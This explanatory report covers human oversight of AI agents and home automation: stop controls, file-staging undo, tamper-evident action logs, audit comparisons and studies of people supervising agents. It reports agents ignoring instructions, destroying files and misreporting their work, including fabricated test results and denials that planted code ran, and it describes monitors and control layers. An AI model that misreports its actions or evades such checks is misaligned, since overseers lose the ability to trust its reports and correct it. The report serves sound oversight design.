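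Other agents have lost instructions as Yue's did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collects 290 reports of file damage and related flaws, 56 of which involved an instruction that the model didn't follow. The model ignored the instruction in 38 of those reports, and compaction removed it from the conversation in 28 (some reports involved both). A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it can't follow one that it no longer has. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026), the agent apologised to Yue and assured her that it wouldn't happen again, but the next compaction could remove that assurance too.

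An effective stop therefore belongs in the software between the agent and the accounts it uses. When the resident presses stop, the software should refuse further commands, end running processes, cancel scheduled ones and withdraw the agent's access. It can still give the agent a few seconds to finish tidily, as in a category 1 stop, as long as access ends when the time is up. Confirmation that deletions have stopped should come from the mail server's records, because agents sometimes misreport what they did.

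*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes this separation for robots. The agent plans the work, while a separate layer checks each action, monitors its execution and handles rollback and human override. In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed partway through a task, unsafe continuation fell from 100% without the layer to 22.2% with it. The layer detected 61.3% of violations that arose during execution, while filters that checked actions only beforehand detected none. The results come from a simulation that the designers built themselves, with no physical robot. They also show that independence solves only part of the problem, because an external stop cannot help with violations that neither the layer nor a person detects.

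### Taking over a moving car

Taking over an automated task is harder than stopping it, because the person has to carry on with the task. Drivers of automated cars have especially little time to prepare for this. Stopping in a motorway lane may cause the crash it was meant to avoid, so the driver has to steer, and the car keeps moving while she gets ready.

At 120 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 33 metres every second. Suppose a driver who has been reading her phone takes the wheel three seconds after a warning, then needs another seven to work out that the lane ahead is closed and a lorry is alongside. The car travels 100 metres before she takes the wheel and another 233 before she understands the traffic. A test that measures only how long she takes to grip the wheel would record three seconds and leave out the seven she spent steering without knowing what was around her.

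A driver can take back the wheel with a movement of the arms, but to regain situation awareness she must find the other vehicles, judge their speeds and predict where they will go. People who only watch a system tend to lose this awareness, and a driver absorbed in her phone has not even been watching. She also has no time to prepare, unlike Bainbridge's plant operators, who could come in early to get a feel for the process.

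The car should therefore allow for all of the time she needs:

warning distance = speed × (time to take the wheel + time to understand + time to manoeuvre)

If the manoeuvre takes five seconds, the driver in the example needs a warning 500 metres ahead. The car should keep steering until she takes over, and give her the reason for the request, for instance "lane closed ahead, lorry on your left". If she doesn't respond, it should slow down and pull over while it still can. If its sensors' range is too short to give that much warning, the design shouldn't rely on a takeover.

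Taking over from the household assistant is slower but raises the same difficulty. The resident can open her email within seconds, but she needs the list of finished and unfinished steps before she writes anything, because she doesn't know what the assistant has already promised the landlord.

### Undoing changes to files

With a good undo, a person doesn't have to catch a mistake while it is happening. YoloFS, the system that accompanies the study of file damage, provides undo for agents that work on a computer's files. It sits between the agent and the disk and holds back the agent's changes, a process called staging.

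When the agent edits a file, YoloFS puts the edited copy in a separate store and leaves the original alone. It also keeps a map that determines, for each file name, whether the agent sees a stored copy, the original or nothing. If the agent deletes a folder, the folder therefore disappears from the agent's view but stays on the disk with its contents. At the end, the user sees a list of files added, changed, deleted or renamed. Only the user can commit the changes, which applies them to the disk, or abort, which discards them.

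YoloFS also saves the state after every command as a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command changed. If the result looks wrong, the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. YoloFS keeps the abandoned states, so the agent can also undo a mistaken rollback.

Older tools such as Git, which most programmers use to track versions, cover fewer of an agent's changes. Git misses files outside the project and any that the user told it to ignore, which are often the sensitive ones. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete. Rolling back a whole disk restores every file, but it may erase work the user did in the meantime.

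The designers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. One command, supposedly a check for coding errors, deleted source files. Without YoloFS, the coding agent Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, the same agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks and accepted the changes in the other three. In one of those three, a script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent took for a normal part of publishing software. YoloFS kept the accepted changes staged, so a user could still have rejected them.

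The tests don't show whether a user would have done so, because a program played the user's part. The three cases that the agent let through looked the most reasonable, and a person at the end of a long session might let them through too. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a deleted file stood out.

On 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, the user had to step in an average of 0.4 times per task, down from 0.9. Another agent, Codex, also averaged 0.4 and completed every task, so staging is not the only way to reduce prompts. But Codex's prompts showed a command without its hidden effects, whereas YoloFS users review what changed.

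### What an undo can't reach

Many victims in the collected reports had no such system. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases were unrecoverable (23% total loss, 17% partial loss), 29% took substantial effort to repair, such as restoring from backups, and 31% were easy to reverse. People are probably more likely to post about a disaster than about a file they got back in a minute, so the unrecoverable share may well be lower in everyday use. In 10% of the cases where the researchers could tell when the user discovered the harm, the user did so only later, perhaps after an undo option would have expired.

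Some effects can't be undone. If an agent reads a password and sends it to a stranger, the stranger still has it after the file is restored. Replacing the password limits what the stranger can do from then on but doesn't recover anything already taken. YoloFS can therefore hold an attempt to read a private key until the user answers, and it denies the read if she doesn't answer in time. It lets the agent change files freely because the user can reverse those changes.

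YoloFS also has no control over effects outside the file system, so it can't recall an email or dry a floor. Holding an email in the outbox for a veto period offers some of the benefit of staging. Physical actions can rarely be held like this, so prevention matters more for them.

### Overrides that happen by accident

An override that is easy to use is also easy to trigger by mistake. The CPSC's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014), a notice from the US product safety regulator, covered about 440,000 household alarms. Owners could silence some alerts by waving an arm near the unit, which is convenient when cooking sets off the alarm. The company found that activity near the alarm during a real fire could prevent it from sounding immediately. The feature was on by default. The company had received no reports of injuries or damage.

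The gesture was a poor choice because people are likely to move their arms in a fire. A button that someone has to hold for two seconds would be harder to trigger by accident, but it would also be harder to reach on a ceiling, so some owners might take the battery out instead.

An override should take more deliberate effort when using it by accident would do more harm than failing to use it in time. An accidental emergency stop usually only interrupts production, so the standard combines a single action with shrouds and careful placement to prevent stray knocks. Accidentally silencing a smoke alarm can kill people, so silencing it should take more effort. In the house, closing the water main could take one tap, while reopening it could require confirmation.

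Nest fixed the problem with an automatic update that disabled the wave feature. The update reached only alarms that were connected to the internet and linked to an owner's account, so the regulator urged other owners to connect theirs.

### When the network or the power fails

A stop button on a phone works only if the phone, the home router, the hub and the vendor's server all work. If each works 99% of the time and they fail independently, the button fails about one time in 25. The failures are often not independent, since a storm that floods the cellar may also cut the power. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets safety requirements for machinery, covers failure of the power supply or network connection under a separate heading from normal, operational and emergency stops.

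Each device needs a safe state for such a failure. The thermostat should fall back on a schedule stored in the house, because stopping the heating could freeze the pipes. The door must open from the inside without power, and somebody outside needs a metal key. A motorised water valve may stay where it was when the power failed, so it needs a handle. A valve that closes automatically would suit an empty house but would be dangerous if the same pipe fed fire sprinklers.

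The assistant's shopping and email may run in a distant data centre. If the resident's internet fails, the assistant keeps working, but she can no longer see what it is doing. One remedy is to give the assistant permission that expires unless the hub renews it every ten minutes. At five deletions a second, it could still delete 3,000 messages before the permission expired, so it also needs the limit of 50.

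The 1996 emergency-stop standard warned about portable controls that workers could disconnect, because someone might grab one that was no longer active. A phone app that shows a red stop button while offline has the same weakness. It should replace the button with "No connection. Turn the brass handle under the stairs." The same instruction should be on a label beside the hub, for anyone at home when the phone is dead.

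## Action logs: what to record and how to make the record reliable

After a stop or a failed undo, the resident still has to find out what the assistant did. A good action log lets her do this without asking the assistant, and shows her which rule or permission to change.

### What a log entry should contain

In the cracked-pipe example, the assistant opened the water main while the family was still away. The table shows a full log entry for that action and who writes each part. The hub passes commands to the valve.

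| Field | Entry | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Action 041, following calendar event 040 | Hub |
| Time | Friday 16 January 2026: request 15:59:41, command 15:59:50 | Hub |
| Actor | Household assistant, version 4.2, acting for the resident | Hub |
| Trigger | Schedule: calendar event "Family home", 16 January | Assistant, with a link to the calendar |
| Authority | Rule 7, version 3: ask before opening the main if the house may be empty | Hub |
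| Human decision | Resident pressed "Allow" at 15:59:48, four seconds after seeing "Open main valve? Family due home today." | Hub |
| Exact arguments | Valve: water main. Command: open. Previous position: closed | Hub |
| Observed effect | Valve open at 15:59:58. Flow at 16:01: 9 litres a minute. Last motion indoors: 3 January | Valve, flow meter and motion sensor |
| Reversibility | The valve can close again. Nobody can recover water that has already escaped | Hub, from a fixed list |
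| Notification | "Main valve: open", delivered 16:00:02, unread at 16:01 | Phone service |

Nine litres a minute in an empty house means a leak, which puts 540 litres an hour into the kitchen. Anyone who reads the log entry later can see that the valve worked, but the calendar was out of date and the prompt left out that nobody had moved in the house for nearly two weeks. The assistant should therefore check the motion sensor before it asks for approval. If the entry had read only "Valve opened, approved by resident", the mistake would have looked like the resident's alone.

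The trigger could also have been a person, a sensor, another rule or the model's own decision. The log entry should name the rule's version, because the resident may have changed the rule since.

Designers often leave an action's exact arguments out of the log. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, examines a draft from the IETF, an internet standards body. The draft's minimum log fields include the action requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. An auditor who sees only "send email: allowed" cannot tell whether the email was a letter to a landlord or a birthday greeting. Another IETF draft proposes a record that links the exact request the system authorised to the request it then sent, so that an auditor can check that they match.

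The hub should record each part as it happens. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes guidance for companies that warns against reconstructing the record at the end of a task. If the flow meter reports something new an hour later, the hub should add a second entry with the same identifier and leave the first one unchanged.

### Why the agent should not write the record

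An agent's own account is a poor substitute for a log. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 207 public reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and misreported events in 11%, for example by making up test results. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. In about four out of five of these cases, a log based on the agent's account would probably have omitted the harm or described it wrongly. The percentages cover only reported failures, so they don't show how often agents misreport ordinary work.

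*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes 62 controlled trials in which agents ran planted code. Only 13 of the agents' final reports mentioned the security issue. In three of those 13, the agent denied that the code had run, although independent logs had recorded it running 2, 6 and 19 times. The agents had noted a risk at some point in 46 of the trials, so failure to notice it explains only some of the omissions.

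An agent's account of its own requests can also be wrong. In a case from *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent reported that it had searched the region "Montreal", but its request specified "Ashburn". The agent may also have incomplete information about what happened to a request. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) points out that the harness, the program that runs the model and its tools, may never send a command or may return only part of the output.

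The record should therefore come from the system that carries out the action, which is the hub for the water valve and the mail server for an email. In YoloFS, the file system that holds back an agent's changes for review, the operating system adds a line to a journal whenever the agent creates, deletes or renames a file. Each line includes the file's previous state, which makes the change reversible. The journal also records when the system blocked access to a protected file and whether the user then allowed or denied it.

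The agent's stated reasons are still worth keeping because no other system can supply them. The log should label them as the agent's own account, as the "Trigger" row does, so readers can compare them with what the hub recorded.

### What a hash chain can detect

Someone may also change the log afterwards. A hash chain makes this visible by giving each entry a fingerprint that depends on its contents and on the fingerprint before it. Suppose the assistant places three orders, and the log uses this toy formula, which keeps only the last three digits of the result:

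fingerprint = (37 × previous fingerprint + 11 × amount) mod 1000

| Entry | Order | Previous fingerprint | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 euros | 100 (starting value) | 250 |
| 2 | 420 euros | 250 | 870 |
| 3 | 35 euros | 870 | 575 |

If someone changes 420 euros to 42, the formula gives 712 for entry 2, which doesn't match the stored 870. If they replace 870 with 712, entry 3's stored fingerprint no longer matches, because the formula now gives 729. If they delete entry 2, the numbering jumps from 1 to 3, and entry 3 refers to a fingerprint that is no longer in the log.

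Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions from a separate machine, recomputes the chain from the beginning and reports the first break.

A person with full control of the log can still recompute every fingerprint after the change. The new chain, ending in 729, is consistent, so only someone who kept the old final value of 575 can tell that it is false. *aiAuthZ* therefore lets operators copy the latest fingerprint to outside storage that nobody can overwrite. The resident's hub could send the fingerprint to her phone every night. Operators can also use the copy to detect the removal of the most recent entries, which leaves no gap in the numbering.

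Now suppose the assistant never logged the 420-euro order. The chain has two entries, with fingerprints 250 and 635, and it passes every check. The copy on her phone is also 635. The log would be identical if the assistant had placed only two orders, so no test of the log alone can reveal the missing one. Zhao proves a general version of this argument. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident logging system and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals for a similar reason. The system protects the events that reach the recorder but can't guarantee that every event will reach it.

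### Comparing records from two writers

The resident can find the missing order by comparing the log with her bank statement. This works because the assistant writes the log but not the statement. She can check each payment against the log to find orders the log omitted, then look for logged orders that don't appear on the statement, which never happened.

Agent software rarely provides a second record. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the harness wrote to the log. The harness's log is better than the agent's final message, but readers have no other record to check it against. When the researchers altered some records and gave them to AI models and a panel of people, the best reader noticed only half of the changes. Zhao reports from the same work that a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of 28 omissions and fabrications,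 while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

Zhao uses the example of a fictional law firm to illustrate how to use several records. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email". To make the claim testable, the auditor narrows it to emails with attachments that the firm's agent sent outside the firm in March. For each one, a person must have approved a permission naming the recipient and the attachment before the agent sent the email. The agent, the server that issues permissions and the mail gateway each keep a log.

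| Email | What the logs show | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| First | All three agree on the recipient and the attachment, and the server recorded the approval before sending | Met the policy |
| Second | The agent recorded a click in its chat window, but the server's complete log has no permission | Broke the policy |
| Third | The agent's log names no permission, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable |
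| Fourth | The gateway recorded an email that is missing from the agent's signed log | Undecidable, because a person may have used the same account |

The second email alone disproves the firm's claim. To confirm the claim, the auditor would need an independent record of every relevant email and a matching permission for each. The fourth email also shows why an agent needs its own account. If the assistant logs in as the resident, the mail server's records won't show which of them wrote to the landlord.

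Zhao recommends reporting the verdict on the third email as undecidable, naming the missing record, and treating its loss as a separate failure. Reporting the email as a violation would be unfair to the firm, since permission may have been given, but treating it as approved would reward the firm for losing its records. A household log should likewise show "Flow meter offline from 15:40 to 17:10" instead of a blank that looks like zero flow.

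### Lineage

A log can list every action correctly without showing where a document's contents came from. Lineage links each output to its inputs. Suppose the assistant uses a bank statement to write a budget, then uses the budget and the lease to write a letter to the landlord. The bank statement wasn't a direct input to the letter, but the letter may still contain the resident's bank details.

Hossain and colleagues, whose approval prompt traced a report back to raw invoice rows, use a cautious rule for this. The ancestry L of a new file includes the ancestry of everything the agent used to write it:

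L(new file) ⊇ L(input 1) ∪ L(input 2) ∪ …

Here L(budget) contains the bank statement, so L(letter) contains both the statement and the lease. The rule keeps this connection visible without assuming that the agent copied any account numbers. But if an agent reads fifty files before writing anything, every output has fifty ancestors, and a warning about all of them would be a nuisance alarm.

In their tests, removing the lineage links cut the number of multi-step violations that the monitor caught from 69 of 80 to 48. With the links kept but some event records missing, it caught 51. Their monitor also separates "unknown" from "allowed". Among all the violations in the tests, it missed seven and marked six as unknown. Someone could investigate those six, which would have passed as harmless if the system had treated missing evidence as evidence of safety. When records were incomplete, blocking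 every unknown case reduced the share of legitimate tasks that the agent finished to 76.7%.

### Finding the cause of an action at home

People who write automation rules for their homes often need help finding out why the rules fail. *Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems* (2024) sorted 190 problems posted about home automations. In 129 of them, the person had already written an automation and needed help to diagnose or fix it. People tend to post when they are stuck, so these posts are weak evidence of how often automations fail.

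Rules can cause problems by affecting each other. *SHACR* (2026), a system for resolving such conflicts, describes three rules at an apartment entrance that together leave it unsecured, although no single rule is the immediate cause. A log can help a resident follow the sequence if each entry identifies the event that triggered the action.

Suppose the resident comes home on Sunday to a house at 13 degrees. She works backwards through the log:

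1. The boiler went off at 14:12. A rule called "Protect boiler" switched it off because the water main had closed.
2. The main closed at 14:11. A rule called "Leak response" closed it because the sensor under the sink was wet.
3. The sensor got wet at 14:10. The flow meter read zero, and her son remembers mopping the floor.
4. The main opened again at 14:30, when her son tapped "open" on his phone. Nothing happened to the boiler.

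Both rules worked as she had written them, but she was missing a rule to restart the boiler when the water came back. A log can't directly record a missing rule, but this one is easy to work out from the sequence of entries.

Home Assistant is a widely used open-source platform for controlling a home. According to its *Troubleshooting automations*, a user can select a change in a device's activity list and see whether an automation, a person or a connected service caused it. If an automation did, a link may lead to its trace, a step-by-step record of that run. According to *Testing automations*, the trace shows what started the automation, which conditions passed, what each action did and how the automation was configured at the time.

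The traces also help explain why something didn't happen. If the resident had written a restart rule that applied only when someone was home, and the system had the house marked as empty, the trace would show "Stopped because a condition failed". A log of only completed actions would contain no record of the attempt.

The activity list sometimes shows "No cause was recorded for this activity", often because the change came from outside the platform, such as from a button on the device or the manufacturer's own app. This message is more useful than a guess because the user then knows to check those sources next.

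Logs should also cover power cuts and lost connections. In *When Smart Devices Are Stupid*, He, Martinez and colleagues surveyed 72 owners of smart devices in July 2018. Twenty-five reported frustrating experiences caused by a power or network failure, and nine participants said they couldn't work out why a device was offline. One described a relative whose outdoor cameras stopped working while she was away from home. She thought someone had tampered with them, but there had been a power cut in her area. An entry from the camera company's server saying "Power cut reported in your area at 18:05" could have reassured her, but only if the company had confirmed the area-wide cut, since an intruder can also cut the power to a house.

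### How much to keep, and for how long

A log of actions alone takes little space. If the assistant acts 300 times a week and each entry takes 2 kilobytes, a year's log is about 31 megabytes. Sensor readings take far more space. For example, a flow meter that stores one 100-byte reading every second produces about 3.2 gigabytes a year. The hub could keep detailed readings only from the few minutes before and after each action and store hourly averages for the rest.

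A log should keep entries for at least as long as people may take to discover a mistake. Home Assistant keeps only the last five traces of each automation by default. An automation that runs every ten minutes has less than an hour of history, and even runs that stop at the first condition count toward the five. A user can raise the limit, but a power failure can still erase all traces since the last restart, so the resident could be unable to find out what the valve did during a storm. The valve's entries should go to permanent storage immediately. She might keep them for a year, while a week is enough for small heating changes.

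Deleting old entries would break a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by calculating each row's fingerprint from a fingerprint of the contents. It encrypts the contents and stores them separately. When the retention period ends, it erases the contents and keeps the row. An auditor can still confirm that the assistant sent a letter on a certain date, but nobody can read the letter. This works less well for short secrets. If the log keeps an ordinary fingerprint of a four-digit door code, anyone can try all 10,000 codes until one matches, so the fingerprint needs a secret key or the log should omit the code.

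### Secrets and other people in the log

The fields that make a log useful also make it dangerous to share. Home Assistant warns that a downloaded trace can contain passwords, the location of a person or phone, and the names of people in the home. A resident who posts a trace on a forum to get help with her heating may publish her door code. Home Assistant tells users to find and replace such values by hand, but it is easy to miss one. Storing a label such as "door code 2" in the log would be safer, because users would have no code to remove. Similarly, the sample entries in Zhao's case contain an attachment's fingerprint instead of the attachment. The fingerprint is enough to prove which file the agent sent.

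Action logs record some people who haven't agreed to it. In a home, the entry that explains why the door opened at noon also records when a dog-walker arrived, and a year of such entries shows how often he was late. Residents can also use the log to watch each other, for example to see when a teenage son comes home. A second record, written separately to check the log, duplicates this information. Zhao recommends that the second record contain only what the check requires, with limits on who can read it and how long it is kept.

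For the door, the hub could store "expected visitor" and keep the name only in the calendar. It could delete the exact times after 30 days unless someone reports a problem. If the family discovers a theft after two months, they won't be able to tell who came in on which day, but they may still prefer this to a permanent record of every visitor. The dog-walker should at least know that the log exists and be able to see the entries about him, especially if the family might use them in a dispute over his pay.

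## Audit dashboards and live views: helping people find errors

A complete log helps the resident only if she can find the mistakes in it. She may check the assistant's work for three reasons. She may want to watch while it switches the home insurance, so that she can step in if it picks the wrong policy. She may want to catch up after work on what it did during the day. Or she may set aside a few hours in January to audit the past year. A screen that works well for one of these jobs often works badly for the others.

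| Job | Her question | What the screen should show first | What can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching now | Should I step in? | The current action, the next step she can't undo, and the stop control | Finished steps |
| Catching up | What needs my attention, and can I rely on the result? | Decisions waiting for her, then the result, what the assistant assumed and what it couldn't find | The full list of steps |
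| Auditing | How often does it go wrong, and where? | A sample of actions with evidence of their effects, and any gaps in the record | Totals and charts |

A count of completed tasks is a poor way to open an audit, because it includes every mistake that nobody noticed.

### Watching an agent work

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how well people supervise an agent on manipulative web pages. They built 16 shopping, video and social media sites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the visitor's data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone. For the other eight, they watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, with its plan in one panel and its actions in another. Participants approved the agent's actions by letting the video play and objected by skipping ahead.

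People who watched the agent had an average avoidance rate of 85% across the 16 designs, compared with 72% for people working alone. Their rate was higher for ten designs, the same for four (all at 100%) and lower for two.

Much of this improvement may have come from the agent. In earlier tests on the same sites, Operator avoided 11 of the manipulations by itself, so a supervisor only had to let it continue. In the other five it stopped to ask the user, and these cases are a better test of supervision. People avoided an average of 54% of them when watching the agent and 33% when working alone. Supervisors often avoided the manipulation by ending the task unfinished when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions.

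Watching the agent also narrowed people's attention to whatever it was looking at. One participant said of the product the agent had clicked on, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the site and realised they might be too small. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they watched and 59% of those they did alone. That difference could be due to chance, so the interviews are better evidence that attention narrowed.

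The two-panel screen probably made this worse. Eight people described switching between the plan and the actions, and often missed something because the display changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made its choices. One participant wanted the agent to offer its top three choices and let her decide. For the insurance, the assistant could show the three cheapest policies that meet the resident's requirements, with the excess beside each price, before it fills in any forms. Tang and colleagues also suggest marking on the web page itself what the agent has read and which options it considered. They didn't test either idea.

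### Whether experienced users supervise better

People change how they supervise an agent as they use it more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people with about 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

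Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users check each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users catch more errors, because a user who refuses an action at a prompt makes the same correction as one who interrupts it later.

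Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other people interrupted because they had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the 32% share also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to inform or correct the agent in about 3% of turns, though nobody knows how often they should have.

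Anthropic offers two other explanations for the trend. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and the product's default settings at the time encouraged new users to approve each action. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Intervention counts are a poor measure of supervision. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 over a few months, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

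Professional experience doesn't guarantee independent judgment. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code, which the researchers had randomly assigned to favour one option. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If there were two options and the agent had no influence, they would have matched it about half the time. Such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, so agreeing with the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, but an expert who adopts whichever answer the agent favours adds little judgment of her own.

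### How many agents one person can watch

Michael Goodrich and Dan Olsen, who studied how people control robots, proposed a formula for how many machines one person can supervise, called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long an agent can safely work without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to attend to it. If each agent can work for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, one person can supervise 12 / 3 + 1 = 5 agents. After attending to one agent, the person can spend three minutes on each of the other four before the first needs attention again.

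This leaves no time for switching between agents. If she needs a minute to remember what each agent was doing, every visit takes four minutes and the limit drops to four agents. If she needs two minutes, it drops to three.

The formula also assumes that the agents need her at regular intervals. If the working times and visits instead vary randomly (following exponential distributions) around the same averages of 12 and three minutes, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of almost four minutes before she gets to an agent when there are five, and about 1.4 minutes when there are three. An agent that pauses while it waits gets less done, and one that keeps working runs past its safe period.

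The hardest part is estimating the neglect time, which should end when harm becomes likely, even if the agent hasn't asked for help. An agent that wrongly deletes five emails a second would delete 3,600 in 12 minutes. The median turn in Claude Code, by contrast, lasts only about 45 seconds. If a developer needs three minutes to review each turn, fan-out is 1.25, so a second agent would spend most of its time waiting.

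A screen that shows several agents should sort them by how soon they need attention, with any agent about to take an irreversible step at the top. If they are sorted by name or start time, the supervisor has to work out which one needs attention first.

### What people miss when they catch up

Most people don't want to watch an agent continuously. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an experimental system whose agent works in a web browser. Its trace of each task contains the agent's plan, actions, explanations, summaries and screenshots.

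In the initial study, participants ran three tasks at once. They asked the agent to put a pizza in an online cart, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could read the trace, watch the browser and take over from the agent. Even so, the result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task and ten of twelve at the aquarium task.

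The errors were small but changed the answer. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the trace listed three items added to the cart and the participant believed it, but the agent had added only two. A glance at the shopping cart, an independent record, would have revealed the error.

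Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and especially hard to return to after doing something else. Many looked mainly at the final answer or checked further only if something looked wrong, but an estimated ticket price can look normal. Some had doubts but didn't follow them up. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

Some of the agent's choices weren't clearly right or wrong. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average, another the maximum and the third only the weekend price. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay less. Only two participants noticed this, one because the system asked her about it and the other because she happened to be watching. Asking about every such choice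 would be tiresome, but a list of assumptions beside the answer would let people correct the ones that matter to them.

### Comparing three kinds of summary

The researchers then wrote three kinds of summary by hand and asked 12 people, eight of them from the earlier study, to judge whether finished answers were correct. The full trace was always available too.

| Summary | What it shows | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers recognised | Average time per task |
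|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | A short explanation of the answer, linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | A checklist of what the answer must satisfy, and a list of assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

For some tasks, "insufficient information to confirm" also counted as a right response.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which helps explain why the flowchart did worst. An agent can visit the right pages in the right order and still misread a price, and a diagram of its route will look fine. The specification directs attention to the requirements the answer has to meet. For the aquarium, one requirement would be that the agent found the price for a five-year-old, and an estimate does not meet it.

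The comparison is only suggestive, because each summary came with different tasks, some of which may have been easier. The gap between the flowchart and the specification on wrong answers is six judgments out of 23. The specification also took about a third longer, and some participants felt lost without the order of events. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

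Participants liked the specification best on average, though every design was someone's least favorite. They rated the full trace most useful for checking, even though people who used it in the earlier study had missed most of the errors in the aquarium task.

### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant screenshot or text. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong.

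The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, an effect size that compares the gap between two averages with the usual variation in results:

g = (new average − old average) / s × (1 − 3 / (4 × df − 1))

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results in the two conditions spread around their averages. The last factor corrects slightly for small samples, and df is the total number of results minus two. People who found an error took an average of 229.6 seconds with the new interface and 270.8 with the old one. The pooled standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds and df was 24, so g = (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 × 0.97 ≈ −0.65. The minus sign means that the average time was lower with the new interface. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For overall accuracy, the researchers used a version of the formula for paired data.

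| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | g | 95% interval for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals are wide because the study was small. The interval for time includes zero, so the data are compatible with no improvement in speed, and the interval for confidence barely excludes zero.

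The published figures imply that people found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from the correct answers. People wrongly rejected two of those with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. With the new interface, they accepted 35 answers, of which 11 were wrong, and they felt more confident about those 11 than people had felt about the wrong answers they accepted with the ordinary trace.

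The new interface made evidence quicker to find, which would explain the time saved. But the ticks were based on the agent's own trace. If the agent falsely claimed there that it had met a requirement, the researchers ticked it anyway, as an automated version of the interface might. Anyone who relied on the ticks was therefore checking the agent's answer against its own claims. The researchers suspect that a column of green ticks added to the false confidence. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

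The ordinary trace may have done better in this study than it would in daily life. Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't normally go to that trouble, especially when little was at stake.

The household assistant's screen should show a tick beside a claim only when something other than the assistant confirms it. For example, "Policy starts on 1 March" could get a tick if the insurer's confirmation email gives that date. If the only evidence is the assistant's own statement, the screen should show "Reported by the assistant, not checked". Nobody has tested whether this would reduce false confidence, but it would remove unsupported ticks.

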